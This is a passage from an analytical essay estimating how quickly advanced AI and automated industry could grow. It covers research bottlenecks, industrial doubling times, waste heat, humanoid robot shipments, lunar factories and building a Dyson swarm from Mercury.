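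The other success is Arthur C. Clarke's 1945 proposal for three satellites in fixed positions above the equator that would relay radio, television and telephone signals to almost the whole world. Clarke was about 19 years early. He got the orbits right but pictured crewed stations. The transistor, invented two years later, made small unattended satellites practical.

Denain and Ho admit that they chose these cases to make their point, and that a full list of failed attempts might look much worse. The cases also support only part of their method, because Tsiolkovsky's and Clarke's calculations showed that something was possible but not when it would happen. Much of the 41-year wait after Tsiolkovsky's calculation passed without serious funding. The German army took on Wernher von Braun in 1932, and his team's V-2 reached space 12 years later. A forecaster in 1903 with the right equation would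 still have had to guess when somebody would fund the work.

Epoch AI answers the remaining objection, that nobody can model a superintelligence, by proposing weaker AI as a lower bound. If a billion AIs, each as good as the best human experts, could develop nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion smarter ones could too. This argument works well if the expert-level AIs would succeed. If they would fail, a superintelligence might still find a route they had missed, although their failure would at least show which abilities it needed.

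### Work that more researchers cannot speed up

Estimating a date requires separating the work that AI can speed up from the work that it cannot. Suppose, for illustration, that a technology needs 60 years of ordinary research, and that AI cannot shorten 6 of those years. If AI does the other 54 years of work ten times as fast, the total is 6 + 54/10, or 11.4 years. If AI does that work a hundred times as fast, the total is about 6.5 years, only about five years less.

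The table shows the same 60-year project with different amounts of incompressible work.

| Work that cannot be compressed | Total if the rest goes 10 times as fast | Total if the rest goes 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6.9 years | 1.6 years |
| 6 years | 11.4 years | 6.5 years |
| 20 years | 24 years | 20.4 years |

For this project to take two years at a hundredfold speed-up, the work that can't be sped up would have to fit into about 17 months. Cotra's prediction is therefore right only if the project involves very little waiting or there is a way to avoid it.

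The table is also too optimistic in applying the whole speed-up from the first day. With the 0.75 exponent from MacAskill and Moorhouse, going ten times as fast takes about 22 times as many researchers, and going a hundred times as fast takes about 460 times as many. At fivefold growth a year, AI would take about two years to reach the first number and four to reach the second.

Estimates of how much AI could shorten this research often leave out the work that AI can't speed up. *The future will be weirder than that*, another forum post, supposes that self-replicating probes are at most 500 years of ordinary progress away and that AI works a hundred times as fast, so the probes might take about five years. If AI couldn't shorten 10 of those 500 years, the probes would take about 15 years.

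However, few delays are completely fixed. Most of the time in flight testing goes to ordinary work between flights. Starship needed 14 test flights over nearly three and a half years to reach orbit, but it was in flight for less than a day in total. Engineers spent the rest of the time building rockets, studying failures and waiting for permission to fly again. Faster design and manufacturing could remove much of that time, although engineers would still have to learn from each flight before launching the next.

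Research on how materials age is harder to speed up. A lunar factory or a probe may have to run for years without a repair crew, and the most direct way to find out whether a part lasts ten years is to test it for that long. Engineers can often shorten the test by heating parts or exposing them to stronger radiation, as Google did with the chips for its satellite. Such tests can miss failures that appear only when heat, vacuum, dust and radiation act together over a long time. A designer in a hurry could accept that risk and launch with spare parts.

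How long a flight test takes depends on the destination. The Moon is three days away, so a team could test lunar machinery, learn from it and send a new version within weeks if rockets were available. Good launch dates for Mars come only every 26 months, and NASA's OSIRIS-REx took seven years to bring back its sample from an asteroid. The nearest star beyond the Sun is 4.2 light-years away, so anyone who wanted confirmation that one interstellar probe had arrived before sending others would wait at least eight and a half years, even at 99% of light speed. But the milestone is launch, and an impatient government or company could skip that test.

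The research time that AI cannot shorten therefore depends partly on how much risk the builders accept. A settlement probe uses few resources compared with what it could gain, so builders might prefer to send a thousand that could fail rather than spend a decade perfecting one. They can take less risk with off-Earth industry, because a new factory that breaks down has to be repaired or replaced from Earth.

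### Evidence from outside software

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the most impressive case so far of AI speeding up a physical science. It has predicted more than 200 million structures. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods would have taken 80 years and 300 billion hours of research to produce what AlphaFold did in one year. They add that AlphaFold does not explain why a protein folds as it does, and that it leaves out details important for drug design, which experiments reveal.

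The 80-year figure overstates how much faster biology now moves. No laboratory would have worked through all 200 million proteins, since most are of little interest, and a drug company that has a structure still has to run trials. AlphaFold was also trained on about 170,000 structures that scientists had determined experimentally over five decades. No comparable data exist for factories running on lunar soil, and collecting them would require building and operating a good deal of hardware on the Moon.

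AlphaFold is evidence that AI can remove a particular step when the data already exist. It doesn't show how much AI would speed up a whole engineering project. Measuring that would require comparing similar projects with and without AI, and such comparisons can give surprising results even for software. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a trial by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, in which programmers who were allowed to use AI finished their tasks more slowly than those who were not. She did not expect the slowdown to last. The trial is a reason to measure speed-ups in laboratories and workshops instead of inferring them from test scores.

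Experience with robotics suggests that it is hard to predict when a working prototype will become a dependable product. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee recalls that Waymo's self-driving software handled about 99% of cases correctly ten years ago. It proved hard to predict when the software would reach 99.99%. The problem would be worse for an unattended factory. If making a part took 1,000 operations and each worked 99% of the time, only about one attempt in 23,000 would finish without an error. If each operation worked 99.99% of the time, about nine in ten attempts would.

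Lee also doubts that AI would have all the knowledge it needed. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because so much of the skill is in workers' heads. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI on these skills, and that a capable enough AI could recover the rest by trial and error. Lee's example bears on their disagreement about how quickly AI far smarter than people could discover radically new technology. Lunar manufacturing has no experienced workers for AI to learn from, so it would depend on trial and error from the start.

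Trial and error goes faster with more machines. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 operations may take one robot months to reveal, but a thousand robots working in parallel do as much in a day as one would in almost three years. Beyond a certain point, the speed of research on off-Earth industry would depend less on adding AI researchers than on how quickly factories could build hardware for them to test.

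## How fast automated industry could grow

Factories can multiply only as fast as people can staff them. If a company doubled its machines without hiring anyone, many of them would sit idle, and factories can't make human workers. Robots that did all the physical work under AI direction would remove this limit, because factories could make the robots as well as the machines. Those robots could build more factories, which would build more robots, and this loop would drive an industrial explosion.

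Rapid growth in automated industry would probably start later than an intelligence explosion and run more slowly. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, points out that a company can run millions of copies of a newly trained AI at once, but would need years to build millions of humanoid robots after perfecting one. Davidson and Hadshar divide the process into three stages and estimate the speed of each, though they call the note rough and say they are less confident than usual in its methods.

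### From directed workers to self-copying machines

In the first stage, people still do the physical work but AI directs them. A worker might wear a phone whose camera and microphone let an AI follow each task and give advice, while other AIs plan the whole factory. This needs no new robots, so it could begin soon after advanced AI arrives. Davidson and Hadshar expect a one-time, roughly tenfold increase in physical output. They multiply three gains: workers become twice as productive, firms are run three times as well, and the number of manual workers doubles as AI takes over office jobs. This gives a factor of 12, which they round down.

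The tenfold figure looks optimistic. Twice as many workers would need more machines and materials, which take time to produce. The threefold gain from better-run firms also assumes that AI could raise the average firm to the level of the best. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving uses a much smaller gap between the best and the average. In a typical US manufacturing industry, a plant near the top gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant, and he thinks AI could close only about a third of the productivity spread between plants.

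The second stage begins when robots can do everything that manual workers do, including building robots. Growth from then on is best measured by its doubling time, which Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways. The first compares the value factories produce in a year with the value of the factories themselves. In 2022, US manufacturing produced value equal to about half of its physical capital, so reinvesting all of it would have doubled that capital in about two years. Better management by AI might make this two to four times as fast, reducing the doubling time to a year or less.

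Their other method estimates how long a robot would take to earn back its price. A $100,000 humanoid that worked around the clock, at twice the average pace, would replace six workers on $40,000 a year and pay for itself in five months. But a fast-growing robot population would have to build new factories, not just rent space in old ones, which would lengthen the doubling time to between one and two years. Cheap AI engineers and managers might shorten it to about one year. The note states the result inconsistently, giving a doubling time "on the order of a year" in the main text and "a few years" at the end of the appendix. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

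The third stage is nanotechnology. Very small machines can reproduce faster because they take in more material relative to their weight. Davidson and Hadshar treat days or weeks as the fastest that robot populations might ever double, based on animals with brains. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

Animal populations are a weak guide to how fast automated industry could grow, because a fly eats sugar and protein that other organisms have already made, while a population of robots would have to start from ore. Von Neumann's imaginary self-reproducing machine had the same advantage as the fly, since it floated among finished parts.

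Davidson and Hadshar also check their limit against learning curves, which show how costs fall as production grows. Judging by related industries, the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. If that pattern held from fewer than 100,000 humanoids up to the 100 trillion that sunlight could power on Earth, the doubling time would fall to a few days on the slowest curve and less than a second on the fastest. No factory could double in less than a second, so the method must stop working at some point, and nobody knows where. Doubling in days or weeks is therefore a guess about the limits of technology rather than a forecast.

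### What the industrial accounts imply

Binder's work gives stronger support for the doubling time of about a year. He uses input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The entries for aluminium smelting, for example, might include the electricity, ore and machining that smelters need. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) recounts that in 1945 Leontief used it to project America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

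Binder takes the US tables for 2017, which cover about 400 industries, and sets the cost of labour to zero. He adds how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly it wears out. He then looks for the mix of industries that would grow fastest if their owners reinvested everything, using a method that von Neumann devised. For every product, this equation has to balance:

output = materials used up + worn-out equipment replaced + (growth rate × equipment in use)

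In an economy that makes only machines, if $1 million worth of machines can make $610,000 worth of new ones a year, after covering materials and wear, the stock grows at a rate of 0.61 a year. Its doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69) divided by 0.61, or 1.1 years. Binder gets this result from the real tables, assuming free labour and today's working hours.

He then adds the main costs one at a time. The table shows their cumulative effect if plants run around the clock, as in a wartime emergency.

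| Assumption added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computer chips cost money | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mines and energy supply need twice the equipment | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Factories and equipment take time to build | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The cost of robots has surprisingly little effect on how fast automated industry could grow. Binder assumes a $30,000 humanoid that does work worth $30 an hour. Working almost nonstop, it would produce about $260,000 of value a year and pay for itself in six weeks. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time with plants running around the clock would rise from 0.9 to 1.5 years.

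These rates describe an economy that already specialises in growth, which no economy does today. Machinery makes up about 1% of US output, but would make up 17% in the mix of output that grows fastest. Binder also models the change from today's economy, using energy production as a measure of its size. If the economy saved half its output and new capital took six months to come into use, energy production would take 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. Growth would approach the headline rate of one doubling per year only after that.

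Existing methods might allow faster growth than this. Binder estimates a doubling time of four to eight months if AI redesigned production for a world of cheap labour. Factories would drop their offices, use cheaper machines that wore out sooner, and revive some older techniques. A 1947 steel mill employed more people than a modern one but used less machinery per tonne of steel, which would be a good trade once robots supplied the labour. This estimate is less certain than the annual one, partly because Binder assumes that AI removes all the time now spent on regulation.

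Leontief's success with steel only modestly supports any of these figures. He was projecting five years ahead for an economy whose structure stayed roughly the same, while Binder applies the method to one in which machinery's share is about 16 times what it is now. The calculation is still much better evidence than the breeding rate of rats, because it is based on what real factories use and produce.

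### The energy payback limit

Any growing economy has to build power plants, and building them takes energy. The energy payback time is how long a plant must run to produce as much energy as it took to build. Binder gives the example of a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, so its payback time is ten days. Even if nothing else limited growth, a fleet of these panels could not grow faster than 10% a day, because it would not produce enough energy to build new panels any faster. Its doubling time would be at least 0.69 × 10 days, or about seven days.

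Solar power today takes far longer to repay its inputs. When Binder replaces fossil fuels with present-day solar farms in the US tables, the payback time for electricity is about 1.6 years, counting everything the farms need from other industries. This implies that the whole economy would take at least 1.1 years to double. No other industry he lists has nearly as long a payback time, so energy would probably be the tightest limit on growth in an economy that ran on today's solar technology.

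Most of the material in a solar panel helps it survive decades outdoors. An economy that doubled every few months would not need this durability, since equipment from even a few years earlier would be a tiny share of the total. Binder sketches a panel that lasts one year, made of plastic film like the sheeting farmers lay over soil. Robots would unroll it and staple it to the ground. With a 1,000-kilometre power line and batteries made mostly of iron ore, the system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. Counting the factories that make it and the delays in building them, the system could double in about 16 days.

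This design exists only on paper. One catalyst in the batteries would have to last a year, but laboratories have shown it working for only hundreds of hours. Binder also relied on an AI model, Anthropic's Claude, to help design the system and size the plants that would build it. Cheap energy alone would not let the whole economy double in weeks, because robots and computer chips have much longer supply chains than plastic film. Binder thinks these supply chains could limit growth more than energy does, but finds them hard to analyse from first principles.

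### How soon Earth would get too warm

A doubling time converts into a date with one formula:

time = doubling time × log₂(final stock ÷ initial stock)

The logarithm counts the doublings. Growing eightfold takes three of them, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

People now use about 2 × 10¹³ watts of power, and Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. One percent of that sunlight is 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, or 60 times present use. Reaching that level would take about six doublings (log₂(60) ≈ 5.9), or six years at one doubling a year. Binder's slower start would extend this to about 11 to 15 years if the first two doublings took 6.6 years in total and the next four took between 1.2 and 2 years each.

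Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat. Releasing heat equal to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs would add about 2.4 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, somewhat less than the heating that human activity has caused so far through greenhouse gases and other pollution. Over time, this would warm the planet by nearly 2°C, on top of the warming already under way. If energy use doubled every year, three more years of growth would probably push total warming above 10°C, which would be catastrophic.

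Solar power on the ground only partly avoids this heating, because the effect depends on what the panels cover. Desert sand reflects perhaps 35% of the light that hits it and a dark panel about 10%, so a panel in the desert absorbs an extra quarter of the sunlight. A good panel turns about that much into electricity, so it heats the planet roughly as much as using the same amount of nuclear electricity would. Panels floating on a dark ocean would add hardly any heat. The panels would also need a lot of room. In Binder's calculations, covering all of Earth's land with his panels would provide about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, so 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts would take a fifth of the land.

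Factories away from Earth could radiate their heat straight into space and would have far more sunlight. Computing would be a natural industry to move first, because its heat would stay in space and its results could be sent to Earth as data. In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, an 80,000 Hours interview, the researcher imagines chips in orbit doing the work of billions of scientists and sending back results such as drug designs.

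This gives people a reason to move industry off Earth during an industrial explosion, but it doesn't guarantee that they would. They could cap their energy use, or spend decades making better use of the same amount. A factory on the Moon would also have to grow from local materials before it could take over any production from Earth.

### Mines, permits and chips

Mineral depletion would make growth more expensive before making it impossible. As miners use up the best deposits, they have to dig deeper and process more rock, so Binder expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines to need two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings. Because mining is a small part of the economy, this would lower the growth rate only from about 0.79 to 0.77 a year.

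Some metals look scarcer. To supply 10¹⁵ watts, a little less than 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs, Binder's solar power system would need nearly all known copper reserves and about twice the known tin reserves. But reserves include only what companies can profitably mine today, and engineers could often replace copper with aluminium. A reader of Binder's series raised the harder case of gold and silver. He calculated that extracting the amounts we mine today from ordinary rock would cost more than the output of the whole economy.

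Oil would run short much sooner. Binder estimates that building four times today's capital would use up most of the oil. Switching to solar farms with four hours of battery storage would raise the doubling time from 0.9 years to about 1.5, not counting construction delays or consumption. The reader who raised the problem of gold and silver also objected that four hours of storage cannot make solar power reliable, and Binder agreed, so even 1.5 years is too short.

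Permits add delay, and delay costs more when growth is fast. Binder gives a formula for a simple economy whose capital would grow at a rate *g* if factories appeared at once. If each takes *T* years to start producing, the actual rate *r* is:

*r* = *g* × e^(−*rT*)

If *g* is 0.79 and every new factory and power plant has to wait five years, the growth rate falls to about 0.24 and the doubling time rises from 0.9 to 2.9 years. Five years is the low end of the current wait to connect a large data centre to the grid. A ten-year wait would raise the doubling time to 4.3 years. Slow permits could therefore make the doubling time three to five times as long, though growth would still be far faster than today's. No growth rate in the tables can overcome an outright ban, but Shulman expects builders to go wherever governments welcome them, as they did in Dubai.

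Computer chips may limit growth more than any other part of the supply chain. A few factories make the most advanced chips, using machines that are extremely hard to build, and some readers of Binder's series thought this could hold back everything else. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that manufacturers could make up for long waits by expanding sooner. He also conceded that he had not looked closely and that the larger categories in his tables might hide the problem. This is a real weakness of the method, because an industry's average costs show how much its equipment is worth but not whether only one company knows how to make a crucial part.

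### Robots in 2025 and 2026

Shipments of humanoid robots are growing quickly from a very low base. The market research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* (City News Service). *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure, while *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 for China alone.

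IDC valued the market at $740 million, or about $30,000 per robot, which is also the price Binder assumes. But he assumes the robot can replace a worker, which the robots now on sale cannot do. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes a Chinese workshop where about a dozen humanoids load parts for car wheels. A robot takes 35 to 40 seconds per load, while a skilled worker takes about 15. The robots needed around 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily, and they logged about 1,000 hours in their first year. The article predicts that humanoids will not be able to do welding, painting or wiring for at least another eight years.

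A robot that works at 40% of a human worker's speed for 1,000 hours a year does about $12,000 worth of work at Binder's wage of $30 an hour. It would take two and a half years to pay for itself instead of six weeks, even if it needed no repairs, so an economy of such robots could not double every year.

How much this matters depends on why the robots are slow. Binder blames their control rather than their bodies. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate through robots, so machines can already do skilled work when a capable mind directs them. If he is right, advanced AI would improve the robots already in service almost immediately. But remote surgery involves delicate work with an expert in charge and engineers nearby, so it is little evidence that a cheap robot could do heavy work for 8,000 hours a year without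 breaking down.

The number of robots in service when advanced AI arrives also affects how fast industry could grow. In Binder's model, more than 20 million are in service about four years after full automation begins. Chinese manufacturers expected to ship about 62,500 humanoids in 2026, up from 18,000 in 2025. Reaching ten million a year would take about four years from 2026 at that growth rate, or a little over seven if output doubled annually. Shanghai aims to have 8,000 humanoids on its production lines by 2028.

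### Whether possible growth is likely growth

No economy in history has come close to doubling every year. In his 1998 essay *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, the economist Robin Hanson compared the economy, which doubled about every 15 years, with computing power, which doubled every two. He concluded that the economy could grow as fast as computing only if new technology met strong conditions, and he found it hard to see how any single invention could.

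Binder's answer is that every past economy depended on workers it could not manufacture. More factories would have been useless without people to run them, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest replacing worn-out equipment. Shulman similarly argues that computers haven't sped up growth because they could do only a small share of the economy's tasks. Doubling the world's computing power therefore raised the computer industry's revenue by only about a fifth of a doubling. Full automation would be a new situation, so slow growth in the past is weak evidence against fast growth after it. But for the same reason, nobody has seen an economy grow at anywhere near Binder's maximum rate, and his tables would not include problems that appear only at that speed.

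The acceleration of growth over past millennia is no more reassuring. A researcher who studied it for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) came to think that any system whose growth rate rises with its size is inherently unstable and could collapse instead of growing explosively.

Grilo (2026) makes a more basic objection in a comment on *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a podcast interview with Binder, which is that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". He seems right about the annual figure, which is a maximum that assumes full automation and that owners reinvest everything. Binder does test less favourable cases, and argues, for instance, that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. But his models don't include the probability that robots will be able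 to do the other 19, or that governments and owners will want the growth.

Demand may be the larger uncertainty. One reader of Binder's series asked who would be "buying a car every other day", and another answered that rival powers could always spend more on arms. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, before counting any new kinds of goods. A tenfold increase is between three and four doublings, so ordinary human wants could drive about half the doublings needed for waste heat to reach 1% of absorbed sunlight. The rest would require demand for something else, such as weapons, vast amounts of computing or an industry in space.

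## From the first off-Earth factories to interstellar launch

A space industry would have to start with machines sent from Earth, and the lighter they were, the sooner someone could afford to send them. Estimates of the minimum mass have fallen steeply. Plans from the 1970s relied on human crews and assumed that about 3,000 tons of equipment would have to come from Earth, according to Freitas and Merkle. NASA's summer study proposed 100 tons in 1980. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) reduced the figure to 12 to 41 tonnes in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*. The estimates fell because robots and 3D printers improved on Earth and the plans became more ingenious. Nobody built a lunar factory in those years, so none of the reduction came from experience of manufacturing on the Moon.

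### A lunar industry that starts small

Metzger and colleagues save weight by starting with equipment that cannot copy itself. Their 7.7-tonne first delivery consists of five excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine for making solar cells, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots and a power station. These would build a cruder second generation, with technology closer to that of the 1700s than to today's and alloys so poor that everything would weigh 2.5 times as much. Later generations would improve until the sixth could make everything it needed, including computer chips.

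People on Earth would operate the first robots by remote control. A signal takes about 2.5 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, so an operator would work in a simulation while the robot copied the movements. By the end of the plan, the robots would need to learn from trial and error about as well as a mouse. Advanced AI would far exceed that requirement, so hardware would be the main limit.

The growth rate depends on the printers' output relative to the equipment's weight. Eight printers each making half a kilogram an hour, with solar power available 70% of the time, would produce about 25 tonnes a year. That is three times the weight of the first delivery, but because the alloys are crude, it would make only about 1.3 new sets of equipment.

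Metzger and colleagues ran this model in two main versions. With the printers at full speed, a total of 41 tonnes from Earth lands on the Moon, which ends up with 40,000 tonnes of equipment and as many as 100,000 robots. With the printers at half speed, only 12 tonnes land over about 20 years, but the Moon ends up with just 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots. The second version needs less mass from Earth partly because it produces so little, and it runs about eight years behind the first.

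Transport would not be the obstacle in either case. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) estimates that landing 12 to 42 tonnes would require 48 to 168 tonnes in low Earth orbit. The upper figure is about 5% of what rockets lifted in 2025. The paper estimates the cost at $0.57 billion to $2 billion a year for three decades.

The result is sensitive to details that nobody has tested on the Moon. Commercial printers of the time made 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour instead of the assumed 0.5, and at that speed each generation could take ten years. Casting parts in moulds might solve this. Only a few peaks near the poles get sunlight 70% of the time, and with sunlight 40% of the time the industry would end up less than a tenth as large. Slow robots would raise the landed mass to about 83 tonnes or add six to eight years. Metzger and colleagues call their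 assessment "very rough".

They assume that the industry triples every year once it can supply itself. At that rate, it would use more energy than the United States within 11 years and a million times as much about 12 years later. But their own model grows more slowly, from 7.7 tonnes to 40,000 in about 12 years, or roughly one doubling a year. At that pace, overtaking the United States would take nearly 17 years.

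An article in *Space Solar Power Review* (1982) had already objected to such plans because no economy had ever grown so fast. The fastest growth its author knew of was Japan's, at about 10% a year. As Binder argues, past growth rates matter less once robots do the work. But Alex Tolley, a biology lecturer who reviewed Metzger's model for the website Centauri Dreams, noted that even with robots, human settlers would be expensive to launch and slow to multiply. The machines might therefore produce goods for centuries with almost nobody in space to use them.

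### The parts that are hardest to make

In the plan, computer chips are the last thing the lunar industry starts making for itself, and they come from Earth until the sixth generation. The third generation builds 90% of its own electronics, the fourth 95%, the fifth 99% and the sixth all of them.

Ending these imports becomes urgent as the industry grows. Electronics account for about 390 kilograms of the first delivery, or 5%. At that share, a million-tonne lunar industry that doubled in a year would need about 50,000 tonnes more electronics, and landing them would require launching more than 60 times the mass that rockets lifted in 2025. Importing only the chips would reduce the load, since they weigh much less than the boxes around them, but it would only postpone the problem. Even if chips made up one-billionth of a Dyson swarm weighing 10²³ kilograms, they would weigh 100 billion tonnes.

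Metzger and colleagues expect that, after a couple of decades of progress in robotics, robots will build chip-making machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. But these machines are hard to build even on Earth, and a lunar version would have to do the same work with lunar materials. The industry could make older, simpler chips, as it would at first under the plan, but even those need very pure materials and precise optics.

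Ellery, in *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting in Net Present Value* (2017), suggests replacing chips with vacuum tubes, which controlled currents in early computers, because a lunar factory might print them from glass, nickel, tungsten and an iron alloy. He would also use steel instead of aluminium, an alloy of iron, nickel and cobalt instead of copper for wire, and electromagnets instead of magnets that contain rare metals. His group had printed the cores of electric motors and built a circuit, modelled on two nerve cells, that steered a small rover around obstacles, but it had not yet printed any electronics.

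Vacuum tubes might be good enough to control a motor or a furnace, but they could not run advanced AI, since a modern AI chip contains tens of billions of transistors. The factory would need instructions from AI running on Earth or on a stock of imported chips. Control from Earth is practical for a factory on the Moon, but a signal to Mercury takes between 5 and 12 minutes each way, so machines there would have to handle most problems themselves.

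Factories that could make all of their own parts would multiply quickly. Ellery calculates that a single machine could become about a million in six years if every machine made two others every six months and none wore out.

### Dismantling Mercury

Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how long it would take to turn Mercury into a Dyson swarm. The planet is about 70% metal, and sunlight there is more than six times as strong as at Earth. The swarm would consist of separate mirrors, each a thin film on a stiff frame, that focus sunlight on engines or solar cells. Half of Mercury's mass would be enough to cover a sphere as wide as its orbit with iron half a millimetre thick, and the films would be much thinner than that.

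The work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. Their power lifts rock into space, where factories make it into collectors that beam power back to lift more rock. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight arrives as useful power and that a tenth of this power goes to lifting rock, while the rest goes to refining or is lost. They also assume that half of the rock is usable and that turning it into collectors in the right orbit takes five years. On these assumptions, Mercury is completely dismantled in 31 years and 85 days.

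It is easy to mistake the five years for the doubling time. Six doublings in 31 years would turn one square kilometre into only about 70, when the full swarm needs 4 × 10¹⁶. The growth is much faster because each collector pays for hundreds of others while the first batch is still under construction:

- Sunlight at Mercury's distance delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre. A third of that, and then a tenth, leaves 300 watts for lifting.
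- Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about nine million joules, so a square metre of collector lifts about 1,050 kilograms a year.
- Half of this is usable, and each new square metre needs 3.9 kilograms, so one square metre supplies the material for about 134 more each year.

Binder's formula for construction delays, *r* = *g* × e^(−*rT*), applies here too. With *g* at 134 and *T* at five years, *r* is about 0.98 a year, which gives a doubling time of eight and a half months. The doubling time averages about eight months over the whole project, because lifting gets easier as the planet shrinks.

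This is also why Mercury would look almost untouched after 27 years of work. The last four years contain about six doublings, so around 98% of the planet's material leaves in that time.

Armstrong and Sandberg say that the details matter little so long as the feedback works. This holds for whether the swarm gets built, but the details have more effect on how long it takes. Their estimate includes the energy for refining but not for building the mines, refineries and launchers, which would also have to multiply. If this equipment raised the energy needed for each collector 100-fold, the doubling time would rise to 2.3 years and the project would take well over a century.

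Figures for today's solar farms give a result in between. According to Binder, these farms take about 1.6 years to generate as much energy as was used to build them. Sunlight at Mercury is about 36 times as strong as the average at a good desert site, so the same equipment might take only 16 days there, if it could survive the heat. With the five-year delay, the swarm would then double about once a year and take about 55 years to build.

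Heat is a harder limit on the final four years. Lifting all of Mercury against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, and refining and losses take nine times as much. If machines on the planet used all this energy within four years, they would release about two billion watts per square metre of ground, about 30 times what the Sun's surface emits. Factories in space could do the refining. But even if only the launchers stayed on Mercury and wasted just a tenth of their energy, the ground would have to reach about 4,000°C to radiate the heat. Hot rock launched from the planet would carry some of the heat away. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the problem of cooling the planet's core but do not include it in their calculation, so their estimate of four years for this last stage is probably too short.

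A smaller swarm would avoid most of this trouble. Capturing 1% of the Sun's output with iron film a thousandth of a millimetre thick would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ kilograms of film, less than 0.2% of the mass of the asteroid belt. The frames and factories would add to that, but building the swarm would not require dismantling a planet.

A swarm closer to the Sun needs even less material, because the sphere it covers is smaller. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) places one at ten times the Sun's radius and estimates that people could build it within decades. The paper gives the mass needed to capture 1% of sunlight as 0.7% of Mercury's, which appears to be 100 times too high, because that much half-millimetre foil would cover the entire sphere at that distance. But a dark plate there would reach about 1,250°C, so only good mirrors could work so close.

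A finished swarm would also need constant steering. *Ground to Dust* (2025) calculates that if the collectors in a complete swarm drifted onto random orbits, they would destroy one another within about a year. *Dust to Dust* (2026) concludes that a full swarm left to itself would "immediately self-destruct". A thinner swarm would have fewer collisions, so one covering 1% of the sky at Mercury's distance might last a couple of decades without control. Armstrong and Sandberg do not think steering is a major difficulty, since each collector has plenty of power to correct its course. But if each collector covered a square kilometre, even the 1% swarm would need working electronics on about 400 trillion of them.

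### How long the growth would take

Growing from 10⁹ kilograms of industry to 10²³, about a third of Mercury's mass, takes log₂(10¹⁴), or 46.5 doublings. Multiplying that by the doubling time gives a quick estimate of how long the expansion takes at any growth rate.

| Growth | Doublings | Time if mass doubles monthly | Time if mass doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-tonne seed to 10⁹ kg | 13.3 | 1.1 years | 13.3 years |
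| 10⁹ kg to a thin-film swarm capturing 1% of sunlight | 31.6 | 2.6 years | 31.6 years |
| 10⁹ kg to 10²³ kg | 46.5 | 3.9 years | 46.5 years |

The formula leaves out the time needed to build the first 10⁹ kilograms (a million tonnes) of industry. Landing that much on the Moon would take more than 1,200 years at the 2025 launch rate, so the industry would have to grow to this size from a seed, which adds 13 years at one doubling a year. The formula also leaves out the years that people or AI would spend designing the seed and getting it to work.

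Monthly doubling would require technology far beyond anything that exists. Binder's plastic solar panels could in theory double in 16 days, but he expects robots and chips to take longer. Cargo from the asteroid belt would also take a year or more to arrive, so an industry spread across the solar system could double every month only if each factory made many copies of itself while earlier shipments were in transit.

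Jordan Stone, who writes about the governance of space, expects construction of a Dyson swarm to begin between 2035 and 2060, depending mostly on when advanced AI arrives, and to take 20 to 60 years. That puts completion between 2055 and 2120. These estimates rest mainly on Stone's unpublished extension of Armstrong and Sandberg's model, which covers building from asteroids instead of Mercury, orbits closer to the Sun, different construction times and the cost of refining. Stone has withheld the work partly because it is unfinished and partly out of concern that showing how easy a swarm is to build could be dangerous, so nobody else can check it. Stone calls the range a subjective opinion.

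One critic asked why construction should take at least 20 years, when a colony of 10⁹ kilograms that doubled every month could consume Mercury in about four. Stone agreed that Armstrong and Sandberg's five-year construction time was very conservative and guessed that days or weeks might be enough. A shortage of some rare material, such as argon for ion thrusters, might then limit the speed of construction. Another critic thought the whole timetable was too fast, because most of the technology does not exist, the groups working on it are small and short of money, and only a joint programme larger than Apollo could develop it quickly. Both critics could be right, because the first was talking about growth after a working seed exists and the second about how long it would take to make one.

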